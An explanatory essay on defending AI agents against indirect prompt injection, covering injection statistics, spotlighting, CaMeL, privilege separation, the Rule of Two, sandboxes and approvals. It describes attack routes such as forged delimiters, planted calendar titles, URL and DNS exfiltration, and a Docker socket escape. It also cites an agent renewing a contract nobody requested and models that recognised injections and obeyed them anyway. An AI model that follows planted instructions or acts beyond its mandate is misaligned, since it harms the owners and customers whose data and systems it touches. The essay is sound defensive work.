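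Even the zero for browsing is uncertain. When an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Ten attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios. Anthropic's result is then compatible with an attacker breaking up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten tries. The safeguards also explain much of the result, since with auto mode on, attacks succeeded even against Opus 4.8 in only one of the 129 scenarios. The result therefore only weakly supports The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 itself may have solved the problem.

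The acceptable failure rate depends largely on how much harm one successful attack could do. Companies tolerate spam filters that miss some messages because deleting one takes a few seconds. If the contact-form agent can only save drafts, a model that resists 99% of attacks may be good enough. If it can email customer records without review, one successful attack could expose all of them, and Willison's standard is more sensible. The company would then need a design that does not rely on the model's judgement.

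### What people have planted so far

Laboratory results do not show how many people are trying such attacks. The best count so far covers public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then removed articles and tutorials about the subject. With two other sources, they confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions on 11,700 pages.

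Roughly one page in 124,000 in the main web sample was affected, and most of the instructions came from the sites' own operators. The categories below overlap because some instructions had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stopping AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
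| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Other changes to the output, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these people were defending themselves against AI systems that collect their content. Some sites put instructions in their application forms to catch applicants who use an agent, such as a request that any AI include a particular word. The 13 attempts to obtain data were mostly direct requests for a system prompt or other secrets, and were much cruder than the attacks on Salesforce or Microsoft 365 Copilot.

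Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 planted instructions on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the web page containing the instruction. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML, which can show that the text was hidden. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the trials do not show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

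The study almost certainly missed some planted instructions. It searched for known English phrases, and an attacker can write an ordinary-sounding request without using any of them. It also used a web crawl of public pages, which does not include form submissions, emails, calendar invitations or private chats. Only 220 of the instructions in the main sample came from visitors' comments and posts, the closest equivalent to a stranger filling in a form.

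Malicious use appears to be growing. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google analysed web data and reported a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure counts planted instructions and doesn't measure how often agents obeyed them.

Confirmed harm is much rarer. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. The attack on Cline is one of the few clear cases of real damage. Victims may have overlooked others, since a successful attack can leave a normal answer and a tool call that looks authorised. To find out whether anyone has tried to attack its agent through a form, a company would have to search the stored submissions and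 compare them with what the agent did next.

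## Keeping untrusted input apart from instructions

An owner can try to stop a stranger's text from directing an agent by labelling the text as untrusted and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. Labels take little effort to add and work with almost any agent, but the model can still disregard them. The owner can also build the agent so that the text cannot determine which tools the agent uses. This gives firmer protection, but it takes more work and rules out some tasks.

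### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest label is a pair of delimiters, symbols that mark where outside text begins and ends. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, treat this as the weakest of three techniques, which they call spotlighting. Each technique marks the text and adds an explanation to the system prompt:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
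- Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in another form, such as base64, which represents data with 64 letters, digits and signs. Capable models can read base64 directly.

The Microsoft researchers tested these techniques on 1,000 documents. Each document had a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword, and an attack counted as successful only if the model did that instead of its task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without protection, 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the same model answered questions about the documents, 8% of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

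Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests, but encoding did, because the model made mistakes decoding the text. GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most of the tests. These are old models and the attack was very simple, so the figures are more useful for comparing the techniques than for predicting how well any of them would work today.

An attacker who knows the delimiters can write the closing one and continue as though the untrusted text had ended. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against fixed delimiters. A random marker for each run is much harder to forge. If the software picks five characters from a set of 30, there are about 24 million (30⁵) possible markers.

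A badly chosen encoding can also help the attacker. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could submit an instruction already scrambled with ROT13, and the defence would make it readable again. Base64 makes this much harder, because most readable sentences are not the base64 form of any normal text.

Even a marker that nobody can forge only shows the model where the outside text is. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's tests of spotlighting on Gemini, which inserted markers every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to react to it. These results suggest that spotlighting may not work by making the source clearer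 at all. According to the paper, the method will probably work less well in some languages.

Delimiters remain a standard baseline in research. In the AgentDojo version, which *RAISED* (2026) uses for comparison, the software puts « and » around every tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Another baseline, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after every tool result. Neither needs training, but sandwiching lengthens the context with each tool call.

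### The labels in Claude Code and OpenClaw

Claude Code labels free text as untrusted data when a caller sends it to start a scheduled task through the API. According to Anthropic, the text arrives in a block named "routine-fire-payload", with an instruction that Claude should not follow any instructions inside it unless the task's saved prompt says to. Text that the owner adds when pressing "Run now" gets the same treatment. The label is meant to limit what someone with a stolen token can do, since anyone who holds the token can send text.

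If a run should act on the text, the owner has to mention the block in the saved prompt. Anthropic's example prompt tells Claude to investigate the alert described in the block. This permission is fairly narrow because the owner sets the task and the alert only supplies the details. An owner who wrote "do what the block says" would let anyone who obtained the token set the task. Someone in a hurry could easily write the second prompt when they meant the first.

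The block doesn't change which tools the run has. If the owner has left an email service connected, Claude can still send email after reading the caller's text.

OpenClaw puts similar markers around outside content, along with a note of its source and, in most cases, a longer security warning. The code in openskynet's *external-content.ts*, which appears to come from a modified copy of OpenClaw, gives each pair of markers a random eight-byte identifier. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one out of 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

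Language models use special tokens to mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. Some software for running models on one's own computer treats the same characters as real markers even when they appear inside an email, so a stranger could make part of an email look like a new message from the user. According to *Prompt injection*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw removes the common markers before the text reaches the model.

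Owners can turn the wrapping off for webhooks, Gmail messages and scheduled jobs, although OpenClaw advises doing so only briefly, for debugging. OpenClaw sensibly treats a webhook's payload as untrusted even when it comes from the owner's own system, which may be passing on text that a stranger wrote.

Mint Security's audit describes this wrapping as OpenClaw's primary defence against injection from external sources. It is a weak defence, because the model in Maloyan and Namiot's trials nearly always scheduled the attacker's job despite the warning. OpenClaw tells owners to keep tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxes wherever a failure would be serious.

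### The argument for enforcement outside the model

Language models receive instructions and data in the same context. Hines and colleagues compare this with early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as people's voices. Callers who learned to imitate the tones could make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models have no such channel.

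A label that marks untrusted input is text in the same context as that input. Random identifiers make the label hard to forge, so it can be good evidence of where a passage came from. But the model can still fail to use that evidence correctly, and the label doesn't prevent it from calling a tool.

A model may therefore follow a label in one run and ignore it in the next, and an attacker can look for wording that makes the model more likely to ignore it. Adaptive attacks have beaten many defences that did well against fixed attacks.

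These three premises show that labels can fail, but not that every agent needs a stronger control. Where a single failure would do serious harm, the owner needs a control that works even when the model makes a mistake. For example, the program that sends the agent's email can block any address that isn't on a fixed list, regardless of what the model has read.

Ordinary software also has faults, such as OpenClaw's many failures to check senders. But once a developer has fixed such a fault, an attacker cannot bring it back by rewording a message.

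### A range of designs

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this rule with current models. Their six designs meet it to different degrees by limiting what the agent can do.

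| Design | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results; text in the request can affect which listed action the model chooses |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
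| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | The value for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Whatever the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action that the request led to |

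The map-reduce design suits an agent that handles many submissions in one nightly run. In the paper's example, an assistant searches a folder for this month's invoices. A separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the assistant to count it as an invoice, but it doesn't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

Context minimisation is meant to stop users from manipulating the final answer. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to offer a huge discount, the software turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words. The model writes the quote from the query's results alone.

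Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten example applications but do not measure success rates. They recommend combining several designs because none is likely to cover every threat.

### How a quarantined model works

Willison proposed the dual LLM design in 2023. At the contact-form company, it could work like this:

1. The software gives the visitor's message to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
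2. The quarantined model returns three values: a subject from a menu of ten, an order number, and yes or no for whether the message is urgent.
3. Ordinary code checks the values and rejects anything that doesn't fit.
4. A privileged model, which can call tools but never sees the message, receives the three values with the owner's instructions and decides what to do.

A visitor could get the quarantined model to mark a trivial message as urgent, but could not ask the privileged model for the customer list, because none of the three values can express that request.

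The company also wants a reply, which has to be free text. The quarantined model can write one, and the software can store it under a name such as REPLY. The privileged model then issues a command to save REPLY as a draft without seeing its text. The software inserts the text only when it calls the tool.

An attacker may still be able to fool the quarantined model. If the company gives that model a customer's record to help with the reply, planted text could make it copy the whole record into the draft. The company can limit this risk by supplying only the visitor's own record, and only after the visitor has confirmed their email address.

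OpenClaw recommends a simpler version, in which a reader agent without tools summarises outside text and passes the summary to the main agent. This reduces the risk, but the summary is free text, so it can still contain an instruction. In PromptArmor's sales workflow, the agent that read the form recognised the attack and still passed it on word for word.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea more thoroughly. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call, and the worker reads the result and returns only values that match a set structure. On AgentDojo, 0.78% of attacks succeeded against the full system and 2.19% against isolation alone. With no attacks, the full system completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% for an agent without the defence. A structure can include text fields, which may be one reason some attacks still succeeded.

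Wen and colleagues also show why it helps to keep outside text out of the main context. When undefended agents worked on tasks with four rounds of tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time if the planted text arrived in the first round, but only 5.88% if it arrived in the third. Text that arrives early can influence more of the agent's later decisions. A trigger payload is usually in the context before the agent has made any tool calls, so it can influence the most decisions.

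### Fixing the plan before reading the text

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent decides what to do before it reads anything from outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model writes a plan with two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the boss's address. The software fetches the calendar only after the plan is written.

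If an event title contains an instruction to delete other events, the agent doesn't delete them, because the plan has no such step. The title cannot redirect the email either, since the plan already names the recipient. It can still change what the email says, so the boss might receive a false schedule or a message that seems to ask for money.

The model has to make the plan from a context that contains no untrusted text. In the smart-home attacks on Gemini, the planted calendar event title took effect when the user later said "thank you". If an assistant made a new plan for each message but could still read the earlier calendar results, the title could influence the new plan.

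A fixed plan also gives little protection when outside text determines what the steps contain. Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. The plan is to read the email, search the user's mailbox for that information and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, the email can ask for something confidential, and the assistant then finds it and sends it to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

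Agents that start automatically may lose less from this design than a personal assistant would, because they usually do the same job every time. The contact-form company wants a lookup, a draft and a summary for every submission. Its owner can write that plan once, so no model needs to choose the steps while a stranger's message is in its context.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, also controls what happens to the data inside the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

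1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, it calls a quarantined model. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
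5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and those records, and either allows or refuses the call.

In one of their examples, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. If an attacker has posted their own address as Bob's, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. This changes the recipient without changing the program's steps. But the interpreter records that the address came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will stop the message.

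The same policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the channel. The owner could require approval in such cases, or have the program look up Bob in the company directory.

Recording who may read a value helps with the email that asks for confidential information. If only the user may read a document, the policy can stop the agent from sending its contents to the attacker, even though the plan includes sending a reply. A sandbox that only permits or blocks email could not make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker could still get sensitive data out in an email that looks plausible.

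CaMeL can track data more precisely than the provenance gate, which treats everything in the session as a possible influence on each action. Because the privileged model never reads outside text, the interpreter can trace which values went into each tool call.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports in general terms that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while performing about as well on the tasks. The result depends on policies that somebody has to write, and a policy that leaves out a dangerous tool does not protect against misuse of that tool.

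CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long run can fail at its last step. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only after the agent has done all the earlier analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the possible paths through the program before the program runs. If a path violates a policy, the system describes the problem to the privileged model and asks for a corrected program. The check simplifies how loops work, so it may reject some safe programs.

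### A calendar agent that reads only times

A privileged model that reads nothing from outside cannot arrange a meeting, because that requires the other person's availability. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) address this in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* by letting the quarantined agent pass on whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list, but not free text.

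They also limit how many values a list can contain, because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence letter by letter, and a model might decode it.

In their calendar scheduler, the user asks the agent to arrange a meeting with someone. The agent emails that person, who replies, and the design handles the reply as follows:

1. The quarantined agent reads the email thread. It returns the suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots, and a free-text description of the meeting.
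2. The privileged agent receives the times but cannot read the description. It compares the times with the user's calendar and decides whether to reply or finish.
3. If it decides to reply, it passes a new set of times to a separate email-writing agent. That agent has no contact with the quarantined one.
4. If a suggested time suits the user, the privileged agent adds the meeting to the calendar. The software inserts the description without showing it to the privileged agent.

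The test used 100 pairs of simulated people. Each person had 10 to 30 events in their week, and every event description contained a secret phrase. The attacker replied to each email with a request for the user's whole calendar. An attack succeeded if the secret phrase appeared in any email the user's agent sent.

The attacker can still influence the result by suggesting only times that suit them or claiming to be busy when they are not. They can also learn more about when the user is free by turning down every offer. A human assistant could give away the same information, but the test would not count it because it contains no secret phrase.

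The meeting description is a more serious gap because the attacker can write it and it goes into the user's calendar as free text. Another assistant that reads the calendar would then read the attacker's words, as Gemini did. The scheduler's own privileged agent also has access to the calendar and might read the description the next time the user arranges a meeting. The design is safe only if the calendar contains no malicious text, and a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations may already contain some before the scheduler first runs.

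The booking assistant described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues avoids this problem because it can look up free times but cannot read event descriptions. The same restriction could work for the calendar scheduler, which needs only the start and end of each event to find a free hour.

Jacob and colleagues built two other agents in the same way. One shops online. For each product review, it receives two scores out of ten, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. It uses the median of each score, so a single malicious review has little effect. The other agent fixes software bugs. It receives the type of bug and the files and line numbers that seem relevant, but not the bug report itself.

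| Agent and test | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop, 500 requests) | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (100 simulated pairs) | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite) | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

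Each test used only one attack text, which would be weak evidence for a defence that depends on the model recognising attacks. This design instead restricts what the quarantined agent can return, so the zeros mainly confirm that it works as intended. An attacker who reworded the text could change the returned values, but could not use them to send a sentence to the privileged agent. The design does not prevent misleading values, which Jacob and colleagues do not count as prompt injection.

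### Two objections, and a message that asks for something

Newer models follow labels well, and attacks on the best models already have low success rates. OpenClaw describes a good model as the first and cheapest layer of defence. For an agent that can do little harm, a good model may be enough without separating untrusted input from instructions.

Separation can also make an agent less capable. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks with the defence, probably because bug reports often explain the problem in ordinary language. The other two agents lost nothing, so the loss depends heavily on whether a few fixed values can hold the information the agent needs.

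Both objections are harder to judge when a message is meant to give the agent a task. Suppose a customer writes "Please cancel order 4417" to the company with the contact form, and the owner wants the agent to handle such requests.

If the label tells the model not to follow any instructions in the message, a model that obeys it will not cancel the order, even for the customer who placed it. The company therefore has to allow some instructions, perhaps by telling the agent to carry out reasonable requests. But a thief who wants to cancel someone else's order could send exactly the same words. The label shows only that the message came from outside, so a model that respects labels better is no more likely to tell the two requests apart. The company needs software that checks whether order 4417 belongs to the person who sent the message.

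With separation, the quarantined model would return "cancel" from a list of request types, along with the order number. The software would check who owns the order before letting the agent cancel it. The customer would get what they asked for without any free text reaching the privileged model. An unusual request, such as delivering to a neighbour only if it rains, would not fit the list and would have to go to staff. The company would lose some automation, but it could add request types that turned out to be common.

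A support manager might make a much more open-ended request, such as asking the agent to find out why so many parcels arrived late last month. No list of request types could cover everything she might want, but she doesn't need to be limited to one because she has the right to direct the agent. Once the software has checked her identity, it can send her message straight to the privileged model, while quarantined models read the customers' complaints. This strict separation limits what strangers' text can do without restricting the tasks she can set.

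This is less safe if she pastes a customer's email into her message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that fixing a plan in advance does not protect against planted text in the user's own request, because the model reads that request to make the plan. The company could provide a separate box for pasted material and send its contents to the quarantined model, but this would work only if she remembered to use the box.

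The second objection is strongest when a stranger's own description defines an open-ended task. A public software project may want its agent to fix whatever bugs people report, and nobody can list those bugs in advance. The maintainers could have someone rewrite each report in their own words before the agent starts, which would keep most of the useful detail but take time. Otherwise, they would have to let the agent read what the stranger wrote or give up some of the fixes, about a third on the evidence from GPT-5.2.

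## Limiting what a triggered run can do

An agent that reads strangers' messages may eventually follow instructions in one of them, however good its model is. Its owner can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends working out the worst action an agent can complete without a decision by a person or another system. Staff at the contact-form company check replies but not summaries, so the worst case there depends largely on what an attacker could get into a summary.

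### Two tests for a dangerous combination

An agent has the "lethal trifecta" when it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send data out. A single tool can supply all three. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests. Suppliers usually respond to such attacks by closing the route the data took, but they can't do this for people who combine tools from different suppliers. Willison advises those people to avoid combining the three capabilities entirely.

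Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta but covers more kinds of harm. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in any one session. If a job needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The agent reads untrusted content | The same |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
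| Effect | The agent can send data out | The agent can send data out or change something |
| Advice | Avoid having all three | Have at most two in a session, or supervise the agent |

The two tests give different results for an agent that can't send anything out but can delete records. Suppose the contact-form company has an agent that removes duplicate customers. It reads form submissions, looks up matching records and deletes the extra ones, and it has no email, chat or web access. It has only two parts of the trifecta, which correctly rules out data theft, because an attacker has no way to receive the data. But a stranger could write a message that leads the agent to delete real customers' records. Under Meta's rule, the agent has all three properties, since the customer database is a sensitive system and deleting a record changes it.

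The owner could comply by letting the agent read only entries typed by staff, or by having a person confirm each deletion. An easier option is to replace the delete tool with one that hides a record for 30 days before removing it. Hiding a record is still a change, so an unsupervised agent would not strictly comply, but staff could undo an attack they noticed within those 30 days.

Read literally, Meta's rule would restrict almost any useful agent, because even saving a draft changes something. Meta's own examples are less strict. Its hypothetical email assistant may read strangers' messages and the user's inbox if it sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

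One weakness of the rule is that it allows an agent to read untrusted text and communicate as long as it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. An injected instruction could still make such an agent send thousands of fraudulent emails from the company's address. Meta expects injection to have no meaningful impact on this kind of agent, but it also lists spam among the threats that the rule does not address, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a meaningful impact.

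Memory causes a further problem because the rule applies separately to each session, which has its own context window. A note saved from a stranger's email could reach a later session that has customer records and an email tool. Both sessions would appear to comply unless the owner counted the note as untrusted input.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This protects the data, but the web pages remain in the context window, so for the agent that removes duplicates, the software would also have to take away the delete tool.

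### A separate identity for each trigger

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to this much older practice, which would also limit the harm from an agent's ordinary mistakes.

An agent with several triggers usually has several jobs. Suppose the company's agent answers forms, prepares a nightly sales report and takes requests from support managers. If every run uses the same account, that account needs the permissions for all three jobs, so a stranger who submits the form starts a run that can read the sales figures. If each trigger has its own account, runs started by the form can have only the permissions needed to answer it. The owner can also suspend the form's account after an attack without stopping the nightly report.

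OpenAI's guide likewise recommends giving agents identities separate from those of employees. Some products make this difficult. Claude Code's scheduled tasks, for example, act under their owner's name. In *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, Fisher (2026) objects to lending an agent a person's credentials. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, the practice makes it hard to establish who carried out an action, which can cause legal trouble over a payment or a medical record.

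A separate account can still have a password that works for years. OpenAI describes a way to issue narrower credentials, which could work like this at the contact-form company:

1. A form submission creates a task. The software issues a token that identifies the run, the form that started it and its permitted purpose.
2. When the agent needs an order, the software exchanges that token for one that can only read that customer's orders and expires after ten minutes.
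3. The database checks the second token and refuses any other request.
4. When the run ends, the software cancels whatever access remains.

The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. DPoP, a method @IT also mentions, ties the token to a secret key that the agent's software holds, so the token alone is useless. Of these measures, only the narrow scope restrains the agent itself during those ten minutes, because an agent that obeys an instruction to fetch every customer's orders will get only one customer's.

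OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the context window. Separate software can add them to each request after the model has written the tool call. The model then can't reveal the credentials, though it can still misuse the tool.

After an attack, the owner has to stop the run and cancel its credentials in separate steps, because stopping a run may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a token does not stop work that has already begun.

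### Read-only tools and outbound address lists

A read-only tool cannot delete a customer record if the database enforces the restriction. If the restriction appears only in the tool's description, it is no stronger than any other instruction to the model. Permissions can also widen without anyone noticing. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a previously read-only connector, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them.

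A tool that only fetches web pages can still send data out in the addresses it requests, as in the ShadowLeak attack. Meta suggests letting a travel assistant open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself. The assistant could still follow ordinary search results, but this would prevent it from adding data to an address.

An outbound address list is a broader control. The network blocks connections to any destination not on the list, whichever tool or command the agent uses. The contact-form agent needs perhaps four destinations: the model's provider, the customer database, the drafts folder and the staff chat. A list this short is much easier to maintain than one for an agent that does research on the web.

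A domain on the list of allowed destinations can expire and pass to someone else, as one did in ForcedLeak. The restriction also has to cover DNS lookups, which carried the data out in SalesBleed. A large service is harder to restrict when the agent needs it for its work, as the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent showed. The list also applies only to the computer where the agent runs. If the agent posts an image address in the staff chat, the chat service or an employee's browser may fetch the image, and the list doesn't cover those requests.

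### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and credentials that a run can reach. It matters most for agents that can run commands, since a command can do far more than a single-purpose tool. A container is a sandbox that gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, so an attacker usually has to find a flaw in a smaller and better-defended boundary to get out. It uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container.

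In either case, the owner can create a fresh sandbox for each run and destroy it afterwards. A malicious line in a startup file would then disappear before the next run. Anything the agent saves outside the sandbox, such as a memory note, would survive.

OpenClaw's history shows that using a container is not enough. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 container advisories, two of them critical and 14 high in severity. They trace the weakness to OpenClaw passing container settings to Docker, the software that runs its containers, without checking them. The developers had assumed that every setting came from a trusted operator, but a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file or an agent able to change the configuration could also supply one.

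Some of those settings removed the isolation altogether. One could connect the container directly to the host's network, and others could switch off Linux's security restrictions. The most dangerous gave the container access to the socket through which programs control Docker. An agent could then use Docker to start a new container with full privileges and access to the host's files. Docker's defaults would have prevented this, but OpenClaw let settings override them.

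The developers' fix blocks certain directories from being shared with the container, including parent directories that would expose them indirectly. The list printed by Suwansathit and colleagues covers system directories but omits /home, where Linux normally keeps users' own files. A list of permitted directories would be safer, because a forgotten directory would then be unavailable to the container instead of exposed. Suwansathit and colleagues also recommend giving the container no network access by default.

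The paper examines the Docker flaw closely, but 22 of the 39 advisories arrived after its February snapshot, so some of the advisories may have other causes. One advisory it mentions does have a different cause, a remote desktop connection to the sandbox that required no login.

### What a sandbox cannot stop

Running an agent in a sealed container does not stop it from deleting customer records by mistake or at an attacker's request. The agent has permission to call the delete tool, and the call is supposed to leave the container and reach the database. The same applies to emails the agent is allowed to send and payments it is allowed to make.

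OpenAI gives an example with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. To keep processing invoices, it tries to renew the subscription. The supplier is approved and the price is within the agent's limit, so neither the sandbox nor the payment system would block the renewal, even though nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

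The service that carries out an action is often the best place to limit it, because it has information that a sandbox lacks. A payment system can reject a payment that doesn't match an approved invoice. A customer database can refuse to delete more than five records an hour, so an attack that might have erased the whole database would cause only a small loss. A rate limit won't stop an attacker who wants to delete one particular record. To prevent that, the company needs a rule about whose request justifies the deletion, or a person who decides.

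### Human approval

An approval request helps only if it shows the approver what will happen. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A request to "send an email with Gmail" would look the same whether the email contained an honest reply or a stolen customer list. The contact-form company's staff need to see the full recipient address, the whole message, any attachments and the name of the customer whose record the agent used. As with Gemini's questions about opening windows, ordinary software should write the request and tie the approval to that exact email.

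A form can start a run at three in the morning, when nobody is there to approve the agent's actions. The software can hold an action, refuse it or let it proceed. Holding works well for replies, since most customers can wait until the office opens, but badly for an agent that must disconnect a hacked computer within minutes. If nobody responds to an approval request, the software should drop the action. If it approved the action by default, an attacker could get anything approved by submitting the form at the start of a long weekend.

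Meta acknowledges that its rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person may be "disruptive or ineffective", and it is researching agents that could supervise other agents. Products are already moving away from asking a person each time. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* notes that Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a classifier screens Claude's actions, the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. A classifier can work at any hour without fatigue, but it can make mistakes. OpenAI advises against relying only on a reviewing model to prevent effects that must never happen automatically.

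@IT reports that NIST likens approving requests by reflex to "MFA fatigue", in which people faced with repeated login prompts eventually accept a login they did not start. NIST also warns that relying too much on approval can weaken accountability, since a person will be on record as having approved an action they never really considered.

The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often people approve harmful actions by agents. Approvers can also have little reason to stay alert. Suppose the company's staff approve 200 replies a day over 20 working days, and one of those 4,000 is malicious. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.975% of the time and would finish much sooner.

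The best remedy is probably to ask for approval less often. NIST describes a "flight plan" approach, in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the software stops the agent if it goes outside them. The contact-form company could send a fixed acknowledgement automatically and require approval only for replies that include a customer's data. Staff would then check fewer messages and have more reason to read each one.

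*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that a user who sees only an agent's final reply may not learn that it carried out an injected action, so the company also needs a log of what the agent did. OpenAI recommends recording who started each task, every tool call and its destination, any approvals, and what changed.

### What official guidance recommends

Official advice largely agrees on restricting access. OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications includes "excessive agency", which it attributes to agents having more functions, permissions or independence than they need. In one of its examples, an assistant only has to summarise email but uses an extension that can also send it. OWASP recommends using an extension that can only read email, limiting its login to read access, and having a person press send. OWASP's lists are voluntary, although customers and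 auditors often refer to them.

David C's advice for the UK's NCSC is also non-binding, and it focuses less on particular permissions than on whether to use a language model at all. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, because attempts to keep malicious text away from the model will sometimes fail. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he writes, the job may not suit a language model.

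*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a NIST blog post of 27 October (Booth, 2026), sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that expires and that the owner can revoke. A person should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet every principle. A company could follow the advice today for its own accounts but might struggle across several suppliers' products.

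Other American documents are less directly useful for a form or calendar agent. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include least privilege, single-use infrastructure and strict lists of permitted network addresses. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and they define a "control incident" as one in which the agent acts without instruction. An attacker's injected order counts as an instruction, so a company whose agent leaked data because of a malicious form would have to classify the leak as an ordinary security incident.

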